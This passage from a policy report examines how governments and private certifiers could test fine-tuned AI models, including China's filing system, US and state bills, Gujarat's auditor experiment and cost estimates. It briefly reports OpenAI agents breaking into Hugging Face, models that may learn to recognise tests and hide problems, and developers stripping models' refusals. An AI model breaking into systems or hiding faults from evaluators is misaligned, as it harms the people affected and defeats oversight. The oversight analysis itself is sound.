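The system covers services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies don't have to file models they fine-tune for their own staff, models used in military research, or services sold only abroad. It is unclear whether the system covers products sold to other businesses. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes interpreted "public-facing" broadly enough to include them, so a company that sells an AI tutor only to schools might have to file.

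Updates are a larger gap. Qian found that the records list families of models, not versions, so two different DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, share one entry. The standard calls for companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an "important" update, but it doesn't define "important" or require a new government test. The regulator reported a change to only one filing in September and October 2026, when more than a thousand models were on the list.

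A filing number proves less than a certificate tied to a fingerprint of the model's weights. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires apps to display the name and number of the filed or registered service they use. A parent can therefore check that an AI tutor's model is on the regulator's list, but not whether the company has retrained it since officials tested it.

The share of Chinese models that the filing system covers is also unclear. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reports that Chinese organisations had released 1,509 large models by July 2025. Cui puts the number filed by then at more than 490, about a third of that total. The other two thirds did not necessarily break the rules, because research institutes build many models that they never offer to the public, and one filing may cover several releases.

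Some companies do break these rules. A national campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products by July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所. That total includes failure to file along with other violations, so it doesn't measure how many companies had avoided review.

### Administration and harm

China's experience weakens the objection that a government could never test customised models in large numbers. The regulator completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. It has kept the workload down by sending unchanged models through registration and leaving updates mostly to companies. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling to keep up and was considering full review only for high-risk models. It may have sped up since then because it has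 more staff or better tools, or because it examines each model less thoroughly.

The system offers much less evidence about harm. The government does not publish failed applications, and failure is hard to define because a company can keep adjusting its model and reapplying. There appears to be no public comparison of harmful incidents involving filed and unfiled models. Even a large improvement in test scores would be hard to interpret, because it might come only from models avoiding criticism of the government.

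The regulator may already hold some of the missing evidence, because officials test models, ask for changes and test them again. If it published the scores for each risk before and after those changes, researchers could at least see whether the reviews make models less likely to give answers that endanger someone's health.

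## Who certifies, and who pays the certifier

China's regulator tests models itself, while American states that want independent checks on AI are mostly leaving the work to private organisations. If the tutoring company hires its own certifier and can replace it next year, the certifier has a reason to be lenient. A government tester doesn't depend on the company for income, but it may lack expertise or come under political pressure.

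### Three arrangements

| | Government body | Private certifier with a government licence | Private certifier without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The government | A public agency licenses several, and the developer usually picks one | The developer, or a customer who insists on a particular certifier |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Usually the developer, though a common fund is possible | Usually the developer |
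| Who supervises? | Ministers, the legislature and the courts | The licensing agency | Nobody, unless the certifier joins an accreditation scheme |
| Who can dismiss it? | The government | The agency can revoke the licence, and the developer can go elsewhere | The developer |
| Who can block deployment? | The government, if the law gives it that power | The government, if the law makes a certificate compulsory | Only customers, by refusing to buy |

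A licence lets the state remove a bad certifier, but only after an investigation, whereas a developer can drop a strict one by not renewing its contract. Licensing therefore does little to reduce certifiers' incentive to be lenient unless the law also changes who chooses or pays them.

### Testing by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. The government appoints its leaders and funds its work, so its survival does not depend on the companies it tests. But its agreements with developers are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the results can stop cooperating. CAISI could still download and test a fine-tuned open model without anyone's permission, but it cannot keep a model off the market.

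Federal politicians have considered going further. In one week in June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, while Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, was circulating (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

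- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This comes closest to compulsory certification.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

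All three target frontier AI, the most capable models, so they would probably not cover a mathematics tutor. The harder case is a company that fine-tunes an advanced model after the government has approved it. Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, the result would depend on whether the law treated the fine-tuned version as a new model. If it did not, a developer could weaken an approved model's refusals without a second review.

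Some analysts want federal law to leave out small downstream developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A definition based on the company lasts longer than one based on the model, because today's most advanced model will soon be ordinary. This approach would also exempt the tutoring company and any other small company that removes a powerful model's safeguards.

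### Dean Ball's licensed private bodies

In 2025 Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, proposed that governments license private regulators instead of testing AI themselves. A commission would license several bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Developers could choose to join one, which would set safety and security standards and audit its members once a year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

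The private body could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission could withdraw the private body's licence. Nobody could stop a developer from deploying a model without a certificate, but the developer would remain exposed to lawsuits.

Ball prefers private bodies for several reasons. Government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and he expects certifiers to need advanced AI to design tests and monitor developers. Legislatures may also underfund an agency even when both parties support its work. Companies might share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that could use it against them.

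Ball's plan relies on competition between certifying bodies, which he hopes would find cheaper and better ways to test models. He also hopes that some would specialise, and suggests that startups selling AI agents built on heavily modified foundation models might have their own body. This is one of the few places where a proposal written for frontier developers addresses customised models. But the certificate would cover the developer rather than a specific model, so the annual audit might miss a fine-tune that the company released the following month.

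Rival bodies could also compete by being lenient. Ball proposes collective punishment to discourage this. Suppose two developers join the most lenient body, and one causes serious harm because the body supervised it poorly. The commission could revoke the body's licence, and both developers would lose their legal protection. Each developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

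This might work for a few large companies that can investigate a certifier before joining. It would work much less well for customised models. The tutoring company cannot judge which certifier will lose its licence in two years. And if a certifier had thousands of clients, revoking its licence would punish them even though they had done nothing wrong. The certifier would know that a commission might hesitate to do that.

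Ball does not settle who would pay. He expects philanthropists to be willing to fund private governance bodies, but a market in which developers compare certifiers on cost implies that developers pay fees. He has pointed to AIM, a London stock market for smaller companies, as a working example. Each company listed there must have a private adviser, who checks that it follows the rules and reports breaches to the exchange. But the company chooses and pays the adviser, who therefore has the same conflict of interest.

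Leicht's *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* supports the general idea but argues that it depends on AI developing in an ordinary market, and would fit badly if governments came to treat AI as a matter of national security. An essay in The Dispatch objects more generally that if private bodies do the detailed work, officials have less reason to stay in touch with experts and understand the technology, so the state becomes even less able to regulate. The plan also needs the threat of lawsuits to be unpleasant enough to make developers join, which gives lawmakers a reason not to improve liability law.

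### How California's SB 813 changed

California's Senate Bill 813 was originally close to Ball's plan. The March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), offered civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. The state's Attorney General would have designated those bodies. By January 2026, according to the analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 813*, a new state commission would have designated "independent verification organisations" instead. The analysis lists Fathom, a group that promotes such organisations, as the bill's source.

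On 24 August the legislature then removed much of the remaining structure through amendments that dropped the commission and the plan for the state to write safety standards. The amendments also clarified that no developer or deployer has to hire a verification organisation before releasing an AI system. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed these changes but still opposed the bill, calling a single-state scheme premature.

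Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to approve verification organisations, according to an article in the State Senate's *In The News*.

Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 on the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that it requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone unregistered from carrying out "covered" audits from that date. OpenAI supported both bills. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, an analysis of the 2025 version, describes rules against conflicts of interest and misconduct by auditors.

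Neither law is limited to frontier models. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for assessing AI systems and models, which could include the mathematics tutor. But the laws define covered audits narrowly. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as assessments of compliance with state law. Xinhua reports that the final laws cover assessments of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. If no state law says how often a tutor must refuse dangerous requests, an auditor could find the company compliant without measuring the tutor's refusals. A certifier that tested only refusals might not need to register.

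### Connecticut's pilot and other state laws

Connecticut went further than California in specifying what a verification organisation must do. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) directs the state's Department of Consumer Protection to run a pilot with at most five organisations. Each applicant must name the harms it aims to prevent, propose an acceptable level for each risk, and explain how it will measure whether verified models stay within that level. It must also describe its policies on conflicts of interest.

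The department can suspend or revoke an organisation's approval if its verification process is ineffective or misleading. It can also do so if a verified model causes the kind of harm the process was supposed to prevent, and that harm reveals a serious flaw in the process. Verification gives developers only a modest benefit, because they can use it as evidence in some private lawsuits but not against the state.

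The Act deals with fine-tuning more directly than most American proposals do. A verification organisation must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, deployment context or intended use. If the tutoring company had its app verified and then retrained it, the organisation would have to decide whether the change was material.

However, the duty applies only when a participant in the programme makes the change. Suppose a supplier has its foundation model verified, and the tutoring company, which has not joined, fine-tunes it. The Act does not require the organisation to reassess the tutoring app. The company could truthfully tell schools that it built the app on a verified model, and a school might think the verification covered the app.

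The Act does not say who pays the verification organisations. The department must run the pilot within its available funds, so developers will probably pay. The Act also lets each organisation propose its own definition of acceptable risk. An organisation could therefore attract customers with a low standard, although the department would first have to approve it.

| State measure | Status in December 2026 | Would it require a test of the tutor? |
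|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813: state approval of verification organisations | Signed in September 2026, with approvals due by January 2028 | No, verification is optional |
| California, AB 1405: register of AI auditors | Signed in September 2026, with the register due by January 2029 | No, it regulates the auditors |
| Connecticut, HB 5222: pilot with up to five verification organisations | Signed in June 2026, to run from October 2027 to March 2031 | No, participation is optional |
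| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act: annual independent audits | Signed in July 2026 | No, it covers major frontier developers |
| Virginia, SB 384: licensing of verification organisations | Replaced by a study | No |

According to its title, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have given the state's information technology agency a licensing role. The General Assembly instead ordered a study of whether licensing is feasible and what such a scheme would cost. The report was due on 1 November 2026 but appears not to have been published.

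Connecticut's pilot may also produce too few verified models to show whether verification reduces harm. The department must evaluate the programme by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. In that time, the organisations have to win approval, find customers and verify models.

### Certifiers without a licence

Private certifiers can start work without waiting for a law. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, published by the Digital Trust Council, Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that the market needs them because buyers can't tell a safe AI product from one that is only advertised as safe. They compare this to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't recognise a good used car won't pay extra for one. Similarly, an AI company that spends money on safety gets little in return. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies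 with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

The proposed certificates would have several tiers and be awarded by bodies independent of the AI industry. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that responsible companies already produce, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher tiers would require evidence that a product benefits its users. For the mathematics tutor, that might mean showing that pupils had learned more.

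Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections to voluntary certification. The first is that companies may lack the data certifiers need. The researchers think most of it exists and mainly needs standardising. The second is that regulation has more authority than a voluntary certificate. They reply that regulation arrives slowly and certification could fill the gap until it does. The third, which they consider the most practical, is that buyers may not care about certificates. They propose building certificates into the decisions of purchasers, insurers and investors.

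The best example for supporters of voluntary certification is SOC 2, a standard for how service companies protect customer data. No law made it compulsory, but suppliers had to adopt it once large business customers began to insist on it. The parallel with AI certification is imperfect because SOC 2 reports come from licensed accountants, who can lose their right to practise. Widespread use also doesn't show that the audits are strict. A school that requires a certificate for an AI model may care only that the supplier has one, in which case the supplier will look for the cheapest certificate.

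The paper notes that certifiers can become too close to the industry. It recommends public-interest governance, independent oversight, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. It does not include a rule on who pays the certifiers.

An unlicensed evaluator can depend on the company it is investigating. In 2026, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the model library Hugging Face. According to the article on the California State Senate's site, OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of free computing credits for this work. METR used them to run a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Without the credits, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere, though none of this shows that it was lenient towards OpenAI.

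### Levels of assurance for frontier audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding system for the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They would have access to confidential information and rate how much confidence their conclusions deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels.

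| Level | What the audit involves | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on what the company tells the auditor | Baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible, needs research and trials |
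| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible, needs research and trials |

A full audit of this kind would be excessive for the tutoring company, but labelling the level of assurance would suit customised models well. One certifier might only put questions to the finished app, while another might inspect the weights and training data. If both issued only a "pass", a school could not tell which check had been done. Brundage and colleagues also want a conclusion to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it no longer hold, which would help with apps that change every term.

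To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial relationships, work under standard contract terms, and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. It proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, with the power to revoke accreditation. It also calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Several authors work for organisations that could sell audits, including METR and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in more auditing. This makes their concern about payment more persuasive, because charging the audited company is the easiest way for such organisations to earn money.

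### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

No experiment appears to have tested how payment affects AI certifiers. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study of factories in Gujarat, India.

Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already limited how many factories an auditor could take on and how many years in a row it could audit the same factory.

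The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories, and randomly chose 233 of them for a different system. It made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

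The other factories continued to hire their own auditors. Independent engineers also checked pollution at these factories, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual levels.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

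Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so a lack of skill or equipment cannot have been the main cause of the false reports. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Central payment might have improved reporting much less without the repeat measurements.

### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

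A state could copy this system without employing any AI testers full time. The tutoring company would pay a standard fee into a fund and submit its model to an agency. The agency would assign a licensed certifier at random, pay it from the fund, and send a sample of submitted models to another certifier for a second test.

Even a modest number of repeat tests can deter cheating. If the agency rechecked 20% of certificates and always recognised a false one, a certifier that falsified ten would have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping detection. A frozen model is also easier to recheck than a chimney, because the second certifier can test the same weights with the same settings, whereas a chimney's emissions change from day to day.

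Chance still makes a single recheck hard to interpret. Suppose a certifier reports harmful answers to 2.9% of 1,000 questions, just under the 3% pass mark, and a second test with 1,000 new questions finds 3.6%. Differences of this size are common even when both certifiers are honest. But if the rechecks of 100 certificates were 0.7 percentage points higher on average, the gap would be almost nine times its standard error. Models that passed partly by luck will tend to do slightly worse the second time, so the agency should compare certifiers with each other before accusing anyone.

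An AI certifier can also be lenient without falsifying anything, for example by choosing easy questions or a narrow definition of harm. This was harder in Gujarat, where the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. A second certifier repeating the same easy test would get the same result, so the agency would have to set the standard itself and keep some questions secret for rechecks. Connecticut's pilot does neither by default, because each verification organisation proposes its own measures and targets.

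Random assignment also conflicts with Ball's plan. He wants developers to choose among certifiers because competition encourages better methods, while the Gujarat results suggest that letting the inspected company choose encourages false reports. An agency could keep some of the competition by giving more work to certifiers whose results held up best in rechecks, so that they compete to satisfy the agency instead of the developers. But the tutoring company might get a certifier that knew little about schools, unless the agency assigned certifiers at random within each specialism.

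### Political pressure and scarce expertise

Giving a government agency control over assignments and standards creates other risks. Ball warns that a central regulator gives lobbyists a single target. A profession that feared competition from AI, for example, might press for rules that made AI products less useful. China's filing system shows that a government can also use safety tests to control political speech. Private certifiers would not prevent this if the state wrote their standards or could revoke their licences at will.

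Ball would therefore limit the commission to licensing certifiers and investigating misconduct, without broad power to make rules. That protects certifiers from political interference but makes it harder to stop them from choosing easy tests. A narrower safeguard would let the agency set the pass mark but require it to publish the standard, its reasons for any change, and each certifier's recheck results. Outsiders could then see whether the agency was favouring particular companies or political views.

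Finding independent experts is a problem under all three arrangements. Many of the people who know how to test advanced models work for AI companies or own shares in them. Ball suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell such shares, barring recent industry employees from certifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Strict rules could leave certifiers with too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors lacking a particular skill could subcontract or work in groups.

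The shortage should be less severe for most customised models than for frontier models. Testing a mathematics tutor requires a good set of questions, software to run them and teachers who can judge the answers, and few of those teachers will own shares in the company. Finding a hidden backdoor is much harder, and a small certifier would probably need help from a national laboratory. The agency also needs enough technical staff of its own to tell when a certifier's test is weak. An agency that leaves all the testing to others will find it hard to check their work, which is the strongest reason to take The Dispatch's warning seriously.

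## Cost and coverage

A certifier with a fixed budget can test many models lightly or a few thoroughly. There are far more customised models than anyone can test thoroughly, but a light test applied to thousands of models will wrongly fail hundreds of honest developers.

### How many models there are

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in autumn 2026, more than three times the 900,000 cited in early 2025. AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) reports that the first million took more than 1,000 days from March 2022 and the second took 335. In the first seven months of 2026, the total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, or about 2,500 new models a day, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's summer report.

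Nobody knows what share of the models on Hugging Face derive from other models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent. The field for naming a parent is optional and unverified, so these include both original models and fine-tunes whose makers left it blank. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models and could compare licences across 320,065 documented links between a parent and a derivative.

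Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer figures of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, and a ratio that implies about 58,000 of Meta's. These total about 292,000, or roughly a tenth of all public models. The true share is almost certainly higher, because this total leaves out other model families and every derivative with no declared parent. By the end of November, Qwen alone had more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

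Many derivatives are compressed copies, not fine-tunes. In one IBM family that Laufer and colleagues describe, the original model has 18 direct descendants, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are compressed copies. But the public count misses models that companies fine-tune on a supplier's service or keep on their own machines. It would probably not include the mathematics tutor.

### Spreading a budget

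CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has a budget of $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way. Sexton considers this too little to assess even frontier models systematically and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. The table shows how much testing each sum would pay for if the centre spent all of it on testing, though nobody has proposed that.

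| Models tested | Number | Per model, from $15 million | Per model, from $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every public model on Hugging Face | 3.19 million | $4.70 | $31 |
| Known derivatives of Qwen, Google and Meta models | 292,000 | $51 | $342 |
| The 1.5% of models with nearly all the downloads | 44,400 | $338 | $2,250 |
| A selected group | 2,000 | $7,500 | $50,000 |

A few dollars would pay for an automated test of refusals, but not for a person to read the answers. Several thousand dollars would pay for a few days of expert time.

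### The cost of one certificate

Certifying a customised model has no standard price, so the budget below is invented. It assumes the tutor answers 1,300 test questions, each answer and each grade takes 500 tokens, and a million tokens cost $50, which 凤凰网 gives as the price of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The budget excludes input tokens, which are cheaper.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
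|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 1.3 million tokens | $65 |
| AI auditing agent | 20 million tokens | $1,000 |
| Expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and teachers' reviews | 7 days at $800 | $5,600 |
| The company's paperwork | 6 days at $400 | $2,400 |
| Delay | One month's lost profit | $4,000 |
| Retesting during the year | Two rounds of automated tests, each with one expert day | $1,730 |
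| Total | | $14,795 |

The certifier's share of the cost is $8,395 per certificate, excluding the company's paperwork and delay. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 1,800 certificates a year, compared with the 497 filings that China's national regulator completed in the first ten months of 2026. The certifier would need about 73 full-time experts. Brundage and colleagues regard expanding the supply of auditors without lowering quality as one of the most urgent problems even for frontier models.

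Published figures for comparable work vary widely. When Liang, Bommasani and colleagues tested 30 language models for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), testing the most expensive commercial model cost more than $10,000. They measured many abilities besides safety, and models were more expensive to run then. The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act (2021) estimated that verifying a high-risk system would cost €3,000 to €7,500, on top of €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements.

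Safety review costs more for medical devices. In the year to September 2026, the FDA charged $26,067 to review a 510(k), the usual application for a moderate-risk device, or $6,517 if the applicant was a small business. Neither fee covers producing the evidence, which can require a clinical study.

### Which costs fall as AI gets cheaper

Cheaper AI most directly reduces computing costs. 凤凰网 lists GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, at $4.40 per million output tokens, less than a tenth of the price of Claude Fable 5, and reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 in one test of web page design. If the certifier could use such a model for grading and auditing, the computing costs of those tasks would nearly disappear. But even a 90% cut in every computing cost would lower the invented budget's total by only 7%, because people and delay account for most of it.

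AI can also take over some of the human work, such as drafting the company's documents, writing new test questions and selecting the answers that a person most needs to read. People still have to decide how an AI tutor should respond to a distressed eleven-year-old, check that the grading model's scores match that decision, and hear appeals. The cost of this remaining work depends on wages. The certifier may also need more experts over time, as models get better at recognising tests and hiding problems.

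Cheaper AI also increases the number of models submitted for certification. If fine-tuning costs half as much, more companies will do it, and those that already do will release more versions. The total cost of certification could then rise even if each certificate costs less.

The losses from delay depend mostly on how long developers wait for review. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) puts the average period of active interest in an open model at about six weeks, with a peak almost immediately after release. China's reviews of fine-tuned models usually take two to five months. A developer who had to wait that long might receive a certificate for a model that most users had already replaced. The tutoring company is less exposed because schools buy for a whole year, but it could lose the year's sales if a two-month delay fell in August.

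### Small developers and open-source projects

A certificate costs about the same regardless of how many people use the model. The hypothetical total of $14,795 is 15% of revenue for a tutoring company that earns $100,000 a year, and 0.15% for one that earns $10 million. The larger company can also spread the cost of a compliance department over dozens of products. A study for the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A small company might abandon its product rather than pay these costs.

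Open-source developers often have no revenue. The spring report found that independent or unaffiliated developers' share of Hugging Face downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many adapt and compress models that others use, so a fee for every version would fall on people who earn nothing from the models. Some would stop publishing, and others would publish anonymously.

Certification would also require more documentation than many developers now produce. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of models had no model card, and that a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". If a certifier wanted a full account of the training data, many developers would not have the records to provide it.

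The rules could also change which suppliers companies choose. 凤凰网 reports that open models can cost about a tenth as much to use as closed ones in some settings. A company might, for example, save $12,000 a year by switching to an open model, but then have to arrange its own certificate, which the closed supplier had included in its price. If the certificate cost more than $12,000 a year, the company would lose money by switching. Large suppliers would then gain customers without offering a better or safer model.

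Lower fees for small companies, as the FDA offers, would help with the certifier's charges but not with paperwork or delay. A free automated test would probably help more, because the company could find and fix most problems before paying for an expert. Grouping related models could also reduce the work. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government register of frontier models in which a developer would keep information up to date only for the most capable members of each model family. This suits a register of capabilities but would work poorly for safety tests, since the least capable member of a family may be the one that no longer refuses harmful requests.

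### False alarms among 10,000 submissions

Suppose a portal receives 10,000 models in a year, and 200 of them (2%) are unsafe. Its automated test catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. These numbers are invented, but a test this accurate would be good by current standards.

- Of the 200 unsafe models, the test catches 180 and misses 20.
- Of the 9,800 safe models, it wrongly fails 490.

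The portal therefore fails 670 models, and only 27% of them (180 ÷ 670) are unsafe. The test catches most unsafe models and wrongly fails only a small share of safe ones, but safe models are so much more common that they make up most of the failures. If only 0.2% of submissions were unsafe, fewer than 4% of the failed models would be unsafe.

A model that fails the test is more likely than not to be safe. A failure is therefore a good reason to examine the model again, but weak grounds for banning the product or publicly naming the company.

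The portal could repeat the test with new questions and reject only models that fail twice. If the two results were independent, the number of wrongly failed models would drop from 490 to about 25, but the portal would miss 38 unsafe models instead of 20. In practice the results would not be independent, because a grader that mistakes a history tutor's account of a battle for incitement to violence will probably do so again.

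A different and more thorough second test works better. Suppose experts examine the 670 failures with a test that catches 98% of unsafe models and wrongly fails 1% of safe ones. The table compares this design with others, at an assumed $100 per automated test and $8,000 per expert test.

| Design | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that fail | Share of failures that are truly unsafe | Cost of testing |
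|---|---|---|---|---|
| One automated test for all | 20 | 490 | 27% | $1.0 million |
| Automated test, repeated after a failure | 38 | 25 | 87% | $1.1 million |
| Automated test, expert test after a failure | 24 | 5 | 97% | $6.4 million |
| The same, but with expert tests for the whole high-risk tier | 12 | 13 | 93% | $13.0 million |
| Expert test for all | 4 | 98 | 67% | $80.0 million |

For the high-risk tier, the table assumes that the certifier can identify in advance 1,000 models that include 120 of the 200 unsafe ones. Experts test all of these directly, and the other 9,000 take the automated test first. This misses half as many unsafe models as using experts only when a model fails the automated test, and costs about twice as much.

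That benefit depends on assigning the more dangerous models to the tier. If the 1,000 models were no more dangerous than the rest, the portal would miss about 22 unsafe models instead of 24 and still pay twice as much. Assigning models to tiers by company size, for example, might do little better.

### Choosing the tiers

Some models need no safety test of this kind. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images. It returns a label, so it cannot output instructions for building a bomb, although its mistakes can do harm in other ways. Sorting models by the kind of output they produce would exempt many from the test and would be fairly hard to game.

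Certifiers could also select models by popularity. According to 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads in total, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of downloads. The first figure is uncertain, since the spring report put it at only about half, but both reports indicate that a few models get nearly all the use. A certifier could cover almost every download by focusing on about 44,000 models.

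Download counts don't reliably measure how many people a model reaches, however. The tutoring company might download a little-known model once and use it with 50,000 pupils, while automated systems inflate other models' counts by fetching the same file repeatedly. Because interest peaks just after release, testing a model only once it becomes popular will be too late for many users. Popularity is therefore more useful for deciding which published models to recheck than which to test before deployment. For that second decision, the intended use and the results of an automated test are better guides.

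A certifier can check whether the tiers are right by having experts test a random sample of models. In the invented example, unsafe models make up 12% of the high-risk tier and 0.9% of the rest. If experts tested 300 models from the lower tier, they should find about three unsafe ones. If they found 30, the certifier would know it had put the wrong models in that tier. But a sample this small would catch very few of the unsafe models, so it cannot replace the automated test.

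Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits of frontier companies combine periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of things that change fast. A portal could divide its work similarly, reserving expert tests for yearly renewals and serious complaints.

Derivatives of derivatives need attention because a model can inherit faults from the models it derives from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that 7% of Hugging Face downloads went to models that developers had derived two or more times. Laufer and colleagues found some chains of derived models nearly 40 generations long. Expert tests of a model with hundreds of descendants would be good value, but each descendant would still need its own automated test.

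### Models that nobody submits

These calculations cover only the models that developers submit. Suppose another 100 people each deliberately remove a model's safeguards and don't submit it for certification. The certifier will still have recorded catching 180 of 200 unsafe models, but the true share is now 180 of 300, or 60%. A voluntary scheme is especially likely to miss these models, since a developer who expects to fail has no reason to apply. A compulsory scheme will also miss them unless somebody looks for models that were not submitted.

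A regulator could easily find some uncensored models because their developers label them openly. Of the 30 trending models on Hugging Face's page in autumn 2026, four had names that included "uncensored" or "abliterated". The second term means that someone has suppressed the internal signal that leads a model to refuse requests. Two of the four showed more than 1.7 million downloads each. Such a name does not prove that a model is dangerous, and people also want uncensored models for harmless reasons, such as writing crime fiction.

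Developers also ignore existing rules when nobody enforces them. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent. Most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, and some apparently breached the original terms. Without enforcement, developers might ignore a certification requirement too.

Hosting sites are well placed to help because they receive each model when its developer uploads it. A site could require developers to name the parent model, then check the answer itself. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples of a model's weights with those of known foundation models. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. At that speed, four computers could scan 2,500 new models a day, and 100 computers could scan the whole site in about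 six weeks.

In a test on 15 real models, the tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates. It raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated or merely similar models, but with so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%, which would mean dozens of mistaken matches a day across the site. The site should therefore ask the developer for an explanation before acting. The tool also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, and Bin Adil and Aamir accept that a determined person could disguise the weights.

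A hosting site could run the automated test itself. At GLM-5.2's price, a test using 1.3 million tokens would cost less than $6, so testing 2,500 new models a day would cost about $5 million a year. The site could show the result beside each model, leave untested models out of its trending list, and ask for a certificate once a model passed a certain number of downloads. These measures would leave researchers free to share unusual models while making it harder for a careless company to adopt one by accident.

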